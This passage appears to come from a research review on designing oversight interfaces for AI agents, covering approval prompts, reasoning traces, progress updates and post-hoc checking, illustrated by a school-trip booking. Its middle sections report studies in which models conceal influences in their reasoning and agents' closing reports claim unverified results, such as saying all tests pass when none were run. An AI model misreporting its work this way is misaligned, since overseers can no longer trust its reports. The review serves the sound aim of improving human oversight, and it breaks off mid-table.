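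Other studies support two more items. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request state whether and how the user can undo an action, for example by restoring a backup. The second item is how much an approval covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared ordinary permission prompts, where "always allow" covers everything a tool can do, with prompts that offered limited versions, such as reading the files in one folder. The 16 participants rated themselves better informed with the limited versions (a median of 5 out of 5, against 4) and more confident about what they had permitted (5 against 3). They also chose "always allow" for 46% of their decisions with the limited versions, against 13% with the ordinary prompts. These results are mostly people's ratings of their own understanding, so they don't show that anyone refused more bad requests.

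A request that contains all six items could go unread. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of the prompts. In Salerno's survey, 32% of practitioners said they check the file that a request names, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. The title should therefore contain the fact most likely to change the user's mind.

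### Two ways to ask about the museum tickets

A poor request for the ticket purchase might look like this:

> **Allow the agent to use buy_tickets?**
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Refuse]

Yes is the obvious answer because the teacher wants tickets, but the request doesn't give the price or ticket type, and "Always allow" could cover every ticket the agent ever buys. Adding the exact arguments would help: "Buy 34 standard tickets for Friday 11 June, 10:30 entry, £288?" But a teacher who doesn't know what the museum means by "standard" would still approve it.

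A better request contains the same purchase and its consequences:

> **Pay £288 for museum tickets with no refunds?**
>
> You said: "Keep the total to £750."
>
> Purchase: 34 standard tickets (30 pupils, 4 adults), Science Museum, Friday 11 June, 10:30.
>
> Effect: With the cheapest coach, the trip costs £683. If you cancel, the school loses £288.
>
> Alternative: Refundable tickets cost £356, taking the total to £751, £1 over your limit.
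>
> Evidence: fare conditions, coach quote
>
> [Buy without refunds] [Buy refundable] [Don't buy]

This is 71 words, or about 18 seconds of reading. A teacher in a hurry can read the title in two seconds and at least see that there are no refunds. The buttons repeat the choice, so someone who skips the middle still has to pick between two kinds of ticket. None of the experiments tested buttons like these, but the buttons make it harder to approve the purchase without noticing what is at stake. There is no "always allow" button, because a teacher who approves this purchase may not want to approve the next one.

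The request leaves out the four other steps the agent has taken, such as checking the opening times, because none of them affects the decision. It includes the alternative because the agent made a choice that the instructions left open, and the teacher may think the option of a refund is worth £1. If both kinds of ticket had the same price and conditions, the request should leave out the alternative too.

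The agent may also be unsure. If it couldn't find the museum's refund policy, the title should be "Pay £288 for museum tickets? I couldn't find out whether they are refundable". Hossain and colleagues argue that people are most useful in such cases, and that a request should state what evidence is missing. The teacher can ring the museum, which the agent may not be able to do. It is more dangerous if the agent misreads the fare conditions and confidently writes "fully refundable" in the title. The request would look as complete as the good one, and a teacher who trusted it would have no reason to open the link.

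## Choosing between the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions

Suppose the teacher learns that the museum won't refund the tickets and asks why the agent bought them. The software could show the raw reasoning that the model wrote during the run, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes afterward. It could also show the *log*, its own record of each tool call and result. These four accounts don't always agree.

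### Four answers to the teacher's question

| Form | Who or what writes it | What the teacher might see |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning text | The model, before the purchase | "Flexible is £356, plus £395 for the coach, which makes £751. That is £1 over, so I'll take standard." |
| Summary of the reasoning | Usually a model, from the raw text | "Compared fares and picked one within budget." |
| Explanation written afterwards | A model, after the purchase | "Standard tickets are the best value for a school group." |
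| Log | The software, as each call happens | Flexible fare found at £356. Standard fare bought for £288, no refunds. |

No model writes the log, so it is the best evidence of what the agent did and what information it had at the time, but it doesn't contain reasons. The raw text gives a reason the model wrote before the choice. The summary leaves out the £1. The explanation in this example sounds sensible but has nothing to do with the comparison the agent made.

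The log can show whether the facts in a stated reason are true, but not whether the agent acted on that reason. If the agent writes that it picked a coach firm because it was the cheapest, the three quotes in the log will show whether it was. The agent may still have picked the firm only because it came first in the search results. That hardly matters for this booking, but it does for the next one, when the first result may be the most expensive.

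Most users can't read an agent's raw reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. Even the full reasoning may not explain why the agent chose a particular tool. *BiasBusters* (2025), which measured biases in how models choose among available tools, reports from a preliminary look that the models often gave no explicit reason for their choice.

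Researchers can find out what drives these choices by changing the tools and watching which ones the agent picks. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) adds a copy of the right tool with one property altered, such as a required access key that the agent doesn't have. An agent that picks the copy has failed to account for that property. This method is useful to developers, who can run many trials, but the teacher can't use it to learn why the agent used a particular website last Tuesday.

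### The traces that people follow best

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the reasoning text that helps models most is also the easiest for people to follow. They compared four kinds of trace on questions about which events overlapped in time. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. The first kind was the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full working. Another model turned that reasoning into the second and third kinds, which were summaries of under 100 words and explanations written after the answer. For the fourth, an algorithm extracted the relevant facts from the passage, so the steps were always correct.

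The researchers recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5, along with three of the NASA-TLX scales. Some of the results:

| Trace | Could follow each step | Fits the facts given | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
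| Algorithm's correct steps | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these medians, but figures such as 3.46 look more like averages.) People found the raw reasoning the hardest to follow and by far the most frustrating. But when the researchers trained four small models on the different traces, the raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of them, and the algorithm's steps did worse than the summaries and explanations. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write separate explanations for people and leave the reasoning text in the form that works for the model.

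The ratings fit daily users' complaints that traces are illegible. But participants only rated the traces and didn't have to catch a mistake. The questions also needed only one or two facts, so an algorithm could find those facts. An agent that has read 40 web pages has no such algorithm for finding the one sentence about refunds.

### What reasoning text did to people's scores

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured how well people worked when they could see an AI's reasoning. The researchers gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on only five. One group saw just the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer.

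| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| NASA-TLX | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The summary raised trust but didn't change performance. People who saw the full reasoning also trusted the AI more, but they solved fewer problems. They didn't notice, since all three groups thought they had solved about eight.

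The result for summaries is more reliable, because that group and the answer-only group both used GPT-5. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third group. They chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the smaller model's writing may have been harder to use, and the button may have caused trouble for some people. The lower score is therefore a reason for caution about showing long reasoning text, but it may not measure the effect of that text.

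Fernandes and colleagues found about the same workload in all three groups, although Bhambri's raters found raw reasoning exhausting. Bhambri's raters only had to follow the text, while Fernandes and colleagues asked about the whole task, which was hard with or without a trace, and their participants could skip the reading. About 35% of those given the full reasoning described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those given the summary. Others asked for a shorter version, and one told the model to "dumb it down".

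### Why a fluent reason is persuasive

People judge how well they understand something partly by how easily it reads, an effect psychologists call *processing fluency*. Someone who follows a clear argument may feel they have worked the problem out when they have only agreed with each sentence. One of Fernandes's participants said the model had "guided me step by step" and made them more confident in the answer.

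Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated the interaction as more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, trust added little to predicting overestimation. They measured everything at the end of the same session, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, but the result fits the idea that people mistake a pleasant exchange for a successful one.

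In the false-trust experiment by Palod and colleagues, some groups saw only the answers or the raw reasoning, while another read an explanation arguing that the answer was right. A different model wrote this explanation after the question had been answered. Even so, 83% of responses rated it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, against 56.5% for the actual reasoning text. People who read the explanation accepted about 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, compared with 61% and 54% for people who saw no explanation.

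People who saw the raw reasoning judged answers less accurately when they found it helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so muddled text was a useful warning. A designer who tidies up the reasoning may remove that warning.

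One group read arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, the best combination in the experiment. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Showing both arguments in an approval request is still easy to try.

### How often reasoning leaves out what drove the answer

Reasoning text is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what influenced the answer. Nobody can tell this from the text alone, so researchers test it with a known influence. They add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether this influence appears in the reasoning.

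In Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These models disclosed following a hint attributed to a professor in 53.9% of cases, but a hint presented as their own earlier answer in only 35.5%.

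A companion paper compares the reasoning with the answer that users see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. A user who reads only the answer would miss most of these influences, and in about one case in eight the reasoning wouldn't reveal the influence either.

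The figures depend heavily on the method. This paper searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which can miss paraphrases or match words that appear by coincidence. Young reports that the choice of classifier can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. A multiple-choice hint is also much simpler than anything an agent encounters while booking a trip. Designers can't use these results to determine how often an agent's reasons are incomplete, but the results rule out treating those reasons as a full account.

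Reasoning can also mention an influence and still mislead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where models departed from a source document they should have followed. GPT-4o typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was departing from the content. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then produced an unfaithful output. Such reasoning looks responsible to anyone who can't compare it with the original instruction.

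### What closing reports leave out

Users who come back to a finished run usually read the agent's closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the logs of real coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The average message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. When the researchers gave a model only the message and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

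Most of these omissions are harmless. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, but few people want to hear about every file the agent opened. The study counts omissions but doesn't measure whether they mattered. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so a report that leaves out a lot is a poor sign that something went wrong.

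More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, which is often reasonable and didn't make developers more likely to change the code later. The measure of resemblance is crude, because it reduces each record to a sequence of six types of action and most reports contain only a few claims, but the pattern held when the researchers allowed for the length of the records. A user who approved the plan and then reads a report that matches it has little reason to suspect that anything changed.

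Some reports also claimed results that the log doesn't support. One said "All tests pass" when the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another said the agent had created a request to merge code, but the log shows no such action. The researchers don't estimate how common such claims are, because the model they used to judge them agreed poorly with a human check. They suggest that software mark any claimed result that no action in the log verifies.

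### Thinking that never reaches the customer

An agent can also leave something out before the user makes a decision, when the omission does more harm. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents with another model playing the customer. Some of the agents had to write private notes before each step.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return several items and cancel a garden hose from an order that hasn't shipped. The shop can cancel only the whole order. The agent without private notes explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. The agent with private notes lists the details and asks the customer to confirm that they no longer need the hose or ordered it by mistake. The customer confirms, without knowing that this will cancel everything else in the order too.

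It would be natural to conclude that the customer should have seen the notes. But the notes that the paper prints don't mention the rule either. They cover the order numbers, the refund method and the reason for cancelling. The researchers tested this more generally by rewriting the agent's reply in failed runs, just before the customer's decision, and checking whether the agent's first change to the shop's or airline's records was then correct:

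| What the researchers added to the reply | First change corrected |
|---|---|
| Padding | 6.1% |
| The agent's private notes from the failed run | 6.5% |
| Facts the customer had received in a successful run | 11.7% |
| Notes from a successful run that also used private thinking | 16.4% |

Adding the agent's own notes worked hardly any better than adding padding. Adding the missing facts helped more, but most runs still went wrong, and about the same share eventually succeeded as with padding (20% against 19%). Missing information seems to explain some, but far from all, of the failures.

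The facts most often missing were corrections of customers' mistakes and rules that limited what customers could do. Li and colleagues also include options, consequences and information the agent looked up without being asked. The museum's refund rule would fit this list.

Private thinking lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and raised it in the other five. A short instruction to tell the customer about relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking for a decision recovered much of the loss. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.3% to 57.6%, almost exactly its rate without private thinking. These are older models, and newer ones may forget less. The instruction is easy to add, and it deals with the problem more directly than a panel of notes.

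### The case for showing reasoning anyway

The agent's reasoning can help users notice that it has misread a request, for example if it treated the teacher's £750 as a strict limit. They can't see this in the log, because nothing in the purchase itself is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people can find mistakes in reasoning when it is short. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step text, people located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of correct solutions. With a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although slightly more people preferred the plan format.

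The experiment made the reader's task easier. Solutions averaged about four steps, and each person saw the same problem solved in all six formats, so they could compare a faulty version with a correct one. GPT-5 also wrote the steps as part of its reply, which makes them closer to a worked solution than to raw reasoning. Lim and colleagues therefore provide a good argument for showing four clear steps, but a weak one for showing 2,000 words.

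Correct reasoning may also deserve some of the trust it gets. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study with 68 people, correct reasons raised trust and confidence, which suggests that readers respond to quality. But statements of certainty also raised both, and an agent can sound certain whether or not it is right. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that a model's explanations improved the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% and their confidence by 25%. People who follow the explanations of a model that is usually right will usually do better, but the harder test is how they do when it is wrong.

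Another argument is that people learn from seeing how a model works. *ReTrace* (2025) turned reasoning text into interactive diagrams, and participants explored it instead of reading passively. They noticed repetition and inefficiency, which could teach someone not to assume the model is always right. The paper doesn't show that they used the model better afterwards. A teacher booking a coach may also not want to learn how the model works.

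Accountability is the most convincing reason to keep the raw text. When something goes wrong, an investigator needs every clue, including unreliable ones. In Young's data, the reasoning mentioned the misleading hint in 88% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in only 33%, so discarding the reasoning would destroy a lot of evidence. This supports storing the text and letting people open it, since an investigator will read pages that no user would read during a run.

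### Which form suits which purpose

| Purpose | What to show | In the school trip |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the agent did | The log, in plain language | "Bought 34 standard tickets for £288. No refunds." |
| Catch a misread request | One line on how the agent interpreted it | "I treated £750 as a strict limit." |
| Accept or refuse a choice | Facts on both sides, with links to the log | Saves £68, but the school loses £288 if it cancels |
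| Learn what the agent can do | A few clear steps, including any that failed | "I couldn't find out whether the coach can park at the museum." |
| Investigate a failure | The full log and the stored reasoning text | The fare conditions the agent read, and the £1 comparison |

An explanation written afterwards is useful for answering follow-up questions, such as what the museum means by "standard". The software should label it as written afterwards and give the model the log, so that the explanation is at least accurate about the events. If the explanation still differs from the log about what happened, the teacher should believe the log.

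## Keeping users informed while the agent works

The agent may work for several minutes between the teacher's request and the finished booking without needing approval. The teacher could watch the screen, take the register or pick up a phone. What the agent shows during that time affects how long the wait feels and whether the teacher notices a mistake early enough to correct it.

### Silence, a progress sign, steps or results

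A designer has roughly four options, shown here a minute into the school trip:

| What the agent shows | Example | What the teacher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Progress sign | A spinning circle, or "Working on it" | The agent probably hasn't stopped |
| Step-by-step updates | "Getting coach quotes" | Which part of the job it has reached |
| Interim results | "Cheapest coach so far: £395" | What it has found, and whether that looks right |

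Companies differ in how much they show users while an agent works. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes three examples. Cursor, a coding tool, shows almost nothing as it works but offers details on demand. Manus, a general-purpose agent, narrates each step. Perplexity, an AI search engine, previews its steps but doesn't show interim results. Companies rarely publish their reasons for these choices, so it is hard to tell how much they are based on evidence and how much on taste.

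### What waiting does to attention

A long-standing rule of thumb in usability research is that people lose their flow after a delay of about one second and their attention after about ten. Agents easily exceed ten seconds. In a working in-car assistant that Kirmayr's team had built earlier, each step took about five seconds on average, so any job with more than two steps would take longer than ten seconds.

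Progress indicators make a delay feel shorter, and software has used percentage bars since the 1980s. But a percentage bar needs an estimate of how much work is left. Pu and colleagues, who built the Sidecar panel, tried to get a language model to predict the length of a wait from the prompt and other early signs. The predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long. Agents try things, fail and go back, which may make their waits harder to predict than those of ordinary software. Showing the time elapsed, such as "2 minutes so far", is probably better than showing a bar that sticks at 90%.

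Pu and colleagues cite research on the *labour illusion*, in which people rate a computer's output more highly when they see signs of it working, regardless of the output's quality. An agent that lists every website it searches might get better ratings without finding better tickets, so designers can't judge a progress display by user satisfaction alone.

Users who switch to something else during a wait still have to keep checking on the agent, because it may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. One participant in the Sidecar experiment complained that "your vigilance is everywhere". Most research on interruptions instead measures how long people take to pick up a task again. Still, not every wait needs filling. People spend roughly 60% of everyday waiting time on leisure, according to a study that Pu and colleagues cite, and short breaks can help concentration.

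### Spoken updates in a simulated car

Kirmayr and colleagues, from BMW, LMU Munich and Augsburg University, compared a voice assistant that stayed silent while it worked with one that reported its planned steps and interim results. The 45 participants sat in a full-size model of a car and read requests aloud to the assistant. One request was to drive to a contact who had emailed his address, and to plan a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%. Half the time, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

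In the silent version, the assistant made a click, displayed "I am planning...", and gave no further information for 18 or 33 seconds. It then gave one long answer. In the other version, it spoke and displayed a short update every five seconds, such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts", and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions took 26 seconds for a three-step task and 45 seconds for a six-step one.

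The paper reports effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Effect of the updates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | Felt faster | 1.01 |
| User experience | Better | 0.54 |
| Trust | Higher | 0.38 |
| Task load | Lower | −0.26 |

Users rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale when it gave updates, although it took exactly as long. When the wait grew from 26 to 45 seconds, the speed rating fell from 4.10 to 3.62 without updates, but only from 5.19 to 4.97 with them.

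The task load rating fell by about 4 points out of 100 with more messages, although the researchers had expected it to rise. They used only three of the six NASA-TLX scales: mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Frustration accounted for most of the fall, and the other two didn't change reliably.

### Why short updates can lower the load

Updates may help because they divide the information into smaller portions. Several participants said the long final answer was harder to take in, and one called it "the same information, but a complete dump". But if portion size were the main reason, mental demand should have fallen as well. The human voice may also help, because listening interferes less with driving than reading does. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because updates helped about as much when people weren't steering.

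The results fit better with a simpler explanation, that silence annoys people because they can't tell whether the assistant has understood them. They can tell from a five-word update like "I have found Lukas Bergheim." Kirmayr and colleagues also worded the requests so explicitly that participants had nothing left to decide, and each update confirmed that the assistant was doing what they had asked.

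Kirmayr and colleagues argue that updates need content. They cite earlier research in which giving a reason for a delay raised trust, while merely announcing the delay did not. But their own experiment didn't include a plain progress sign, such as "Working on it", so it can't show how much of the updates' benefit came from their content.

The assistant in the experiment never made a mistake, and all four measures were ratings, so the results show that people like updates but not that updates help them catch errors. Kirmayr and colleagues limit their advice to runs of up to about a minute. They warn that updates may interfere when the user's other activity needs the same sense, such as writing a document alongside a writing assistant. In interviews afterwards, some participants wanted a single summary while they listened to music or had a passenger, others wanted the updates regardless, and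 many asked for a way to mute them.

### Picking out decisions during the run

The Sidecar experiment tested a more ambitious kind of update, shown in a panel beside the agent's chat. A separate language model reads the agent's reasoning text, code and other output as they appear, and lists two kinds of suggestion in small type. Decision cards show implicit decisions, such as the formula an agent used to work out how many dishes a party needs. Explore cards contain ideas, such as keeping track of guests' allergies. Users can also ask questions in the panel, but it can't change the agent's work.

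Sixteen people did one task with the panel and one without. Half of them built small web tools, such as a sign-up sheet for a shared meal, and half made sets of short promotional videos. The researchers recorded 119 waits, typically a little over a minute long. Ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
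| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| My attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| I made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| I considered new alternatives | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The panel clearly kept people on the task, and they found it more demanding. A designer would most want a list of decisions to help people notice unrequested choices and understand the agent, but the differences in both could easily be due to chance. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a real improvement, and six of them did describe discovering an unwanted decision during a run. One saw that the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person understood what the agent was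 doing only when the finished screen appeared.

The rise in mental demand also needs careful interpretation, because people who spend a third of the wait answering messages or shopping will naturally rate the task as undemanding. Some of the extra effort was useful thinking about the task, which participants welcomed. They also had to interpret the suggestions and work out how these related to the main chat, and better design could reduce that effort.

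### Which suggestions helped and which got in the way

Participants opened 45 of the 112 suggestions and dismissed only five. They ignored the rest. The researchers intended this because the people they had interviewed earlier didn't want pop-ups.

The most useful suggestions concerned something the agent had just done or the user was already considering. One participant was already doubting the darkened edges of a video when a suggestion raised the same point. The same person rejected advice about camera speed because it assumed a fault in a video that hadn't appeared yet. Another was comfortable thinking one step ahead but no further. New suggestions that arrived while this participant was still following up an old one led to a "loop of thinking ahead".

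An accurate suggestion could also be of little use to the person who received it. A designer with no coding background saw real gaps in an algorithm, but had deliberately left such matters to the agent and would rather have known where it got the spacing and font. In creative work, even an irrelevant idea could help. Suggestions about the personality of cartoon dogs prompted one participant to add a closing shot of the restaurant's logo, which nobody had proposed.

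An agent may not notice that it has made an implicit decision. Sidecar partly addresses this by using a second model to compare the instructions with the work, which can find choices the agent never flagged. However, the experiment didn't measure how many choices the second model missed, and users may assume that a short list is complete. Many participants also paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. Five said novelty had added to their interest, so people might look at the panel less after a month.

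### Pausing after each meaningful step

Designers can also keep people involved by stopping the agent at intervals. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel and waits for the user after each step. The user can read an explanation, ask a question, correct that step alone, or go back and try a different route while keeping the original.

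The hard part was deciding what counts as a step. In an early study with eight people, very small steps felt wordy and disruptive, while large ones were difficult to check. Pista therefore pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups minor operations. It also shows the formula behind a change instead of highlighting every affected cell, so the user has only one formula to check even if it fills 500 cells.

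Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then used Pista for one task and an ordinary version of the same agent for another. The ordinary version made its changes directly and wrote a summary. The results were:

| | Ordinary agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

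People also sent fewer prompts with Pista. The paper gives its average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, compared with 4.00 for the ordinary agent. The prompts were shorter too, probably because someone correcting a single step doesn't have to describe the whole task again.

The strongest result is that Pista's users gave better explanations of what the agent had done and why. The researchers measured this by counting the steps, mechanisms and formulas in each person's answer. Pista's users understood more, but their spreadsheets were hardly any better. Both groups missed about half the requirements. The small difference in the number of problems detected may be due to chance, and that number includes problems the software pointed out.

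Participants reported more trust in Pista, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Sabouri and colleagues consider this trust well founded because participants had watched the work happen. They may be right, but accuracy barely changed, and one participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", so a designer shouldn't assume the extra trust was deserved. The study also didn't measure time, so we don't know how much the pauses slowed the work. If a user left the room, the whole run would have to wait for them to return.

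### Cars that explain themselves

Research on automated cars gives the most direct evidence on whether to explain an action before or after it happens. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator and had the car respond to surprises such as an approaching police vehicle. The car either gave no explanation, explained seven seconds before acting, explained within a second afterwards, or explained first and then asked permission.

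People rated their trust highest when the car explained its actions before taking them. Explaining afterwards was no better than giving no explanation, and neither was the average of the two kinds of explanation. Workload and anxiety didn't differ reliably between the four versions. When participants ranked the versions by trust, they put asking permission about level with explaining first, but they liked it less and rated the car as less intelligent. Asking permission for actions that don't need it may therefore make an agent seem less capable, as well as taking up the user's time.

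The car always acted reasonably, so the experiment tested whether explanations reassured people, not whether they helped people catch errors. Each version also had its own set of surprises, which may account for some of the differences. But the pattern agrees with earlier experiments that Du and colleagues reviewed. Explanations before an action tended to raise trust or acceptance, while an explanation after a car had asked the driver to take over made people feel they understood more but didn't raise their trust.

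One of those earlier experiments, by Koo and colleagues in 2015, compared "how" messages, which describe what the car is doing, such as braking, with "why" messages, which give the cause, such as an obstacle ahead. Drivers felt most positive about "why" messages alone. They drove most safely with both kinds and least safely with "how" messages alone. Many agents show little besides "how" messages, such as "Buying tickets," while they work.

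More information isn't always safer, even when people want it. Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred more information, although it may have slowed their reactions to hazards. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on real roads in *What and When to Explain?*. Their passengers favoured explanations at critical and risky moments over a continuous stream, according to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024). *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) gives each moment of a drive a score from 0 to 1 for how much it needs an explanation. An agent could score its own steps in a similar way, with a low score for opening a web page and a high one for finding that a ticket is non-refundable.

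### Timing, length and pace

In-car updates reduced frustration, but Sidecar doubled the rating for mental demand. This is most likely because the in-car updates told people what they already wanted to know, whether the assistant was working on the task, while Sidecar raised questions they hadn't thought of. Both can be worthwhile, but a new question takes attention, so an agent should raise one only if the answer could change what it does next.

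An agent should update the user after it learns something and before it acts on it. "Refundable tickets would put the trip £1 over budget" is useful before the purchase but just annoying afterwards. Seven seconds' notice works for someone sitting in a car, but a teacher taking the register will miss the message. The agent therefore still needs to request approval for actions that are costly and irreversible.

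Updates should be short enough to take in at a glance. The in-car updates averaged about nine words, and most gave a result or a reason along with the step. Pista's rule about what deserves a pause also works well for updates, which should report changes and decisions and leave out the minor operations in between.

An update every five seconds suits a 45-second task, but over 20 minutes it would produce 240 updates, which at ten words each would take ten minutes to read. None of these experiments tested waits that long, so advice about them is partly guesswork. It seems sensible for the agent to outline its plan, tell the user they can leave, and call them back only for a decision, a problem or the finished result. If the user stays, the display can silently keep the latest result in view. The agent should also hold back new suggestions while the user is typing, as Sidecar does.

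In the school trip, the seven tool calls would need only three updates:

> The museum has space at 10:30 on 11 June.
>
> The cheapest coach costs £395 and has 49 seats. I haven't confirmed it can park at the museum.
>
> I've drafted the letter, assuming packed lunches.

These updates total 27 words, or about seven seconds of reading. The agent should ask to pay for the tickets and the coach between the second and third updates. Choosing packed lunches is also an implicit decision, but the agent only needs to mention it in an update because the teacher can still change the letter.

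## Helping users check the work afterwards

By the time the teacher has taken the register, the agent has booked the tickets and the coach and saved the letter in the class folder. The teacher now has to decide whether to keep the coach and send the letter. Redoing the whole job would catch most mistakes, but it would leave little reason to use an agent.

A check at this stage can still lead the teacher to correct the letter or cancel the coach in time, though it can't recover money spent on non-refundable tickets. It is especially useful when the user only asked a question, such as which ticket is cheapest, because a wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it.

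Sabouri and colleagues, who built the spreadsheet agent that pauses after each step, argue that users should check the work during the run, not only after it. But many users leave during a run, so they need a way to check afterwards too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that how much a human check can catch depends on which layer of the work the person can observe. A teacher who reads only the letter can't tell whether the coach firm agreed to the price.

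### Small errors in a long trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research tested how well people can check an agent's work afterwards. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

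In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket and in 5 of 10 attempts to list the tuna starters on a recipe site. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

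The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay less. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

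These figures are for the final result of the person and the agent together, so they don't measure checking alone. Some of the errors were also partly a matter of opinion. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation. Still, nine of the 12 complained that the plans, screenshots and text were too long or repetitive. Several looked at the trace only if the final answer seemed odd, so they could miss an error that looks normal, such as an estimated youth price.

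### A flowchart, a cited summary and a list of requirements

The second study tested three shorter summaries, which the researchers made by hand from real runs. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The cited summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. The list of requirements contained the conditions a correct answer had to meet, each ticked off, followed by the agent's assumptions. For a family's aquarium passes, a requirement might be that the price covers a five-year-old, and an assumption might be that the family won't bring guests.

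| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
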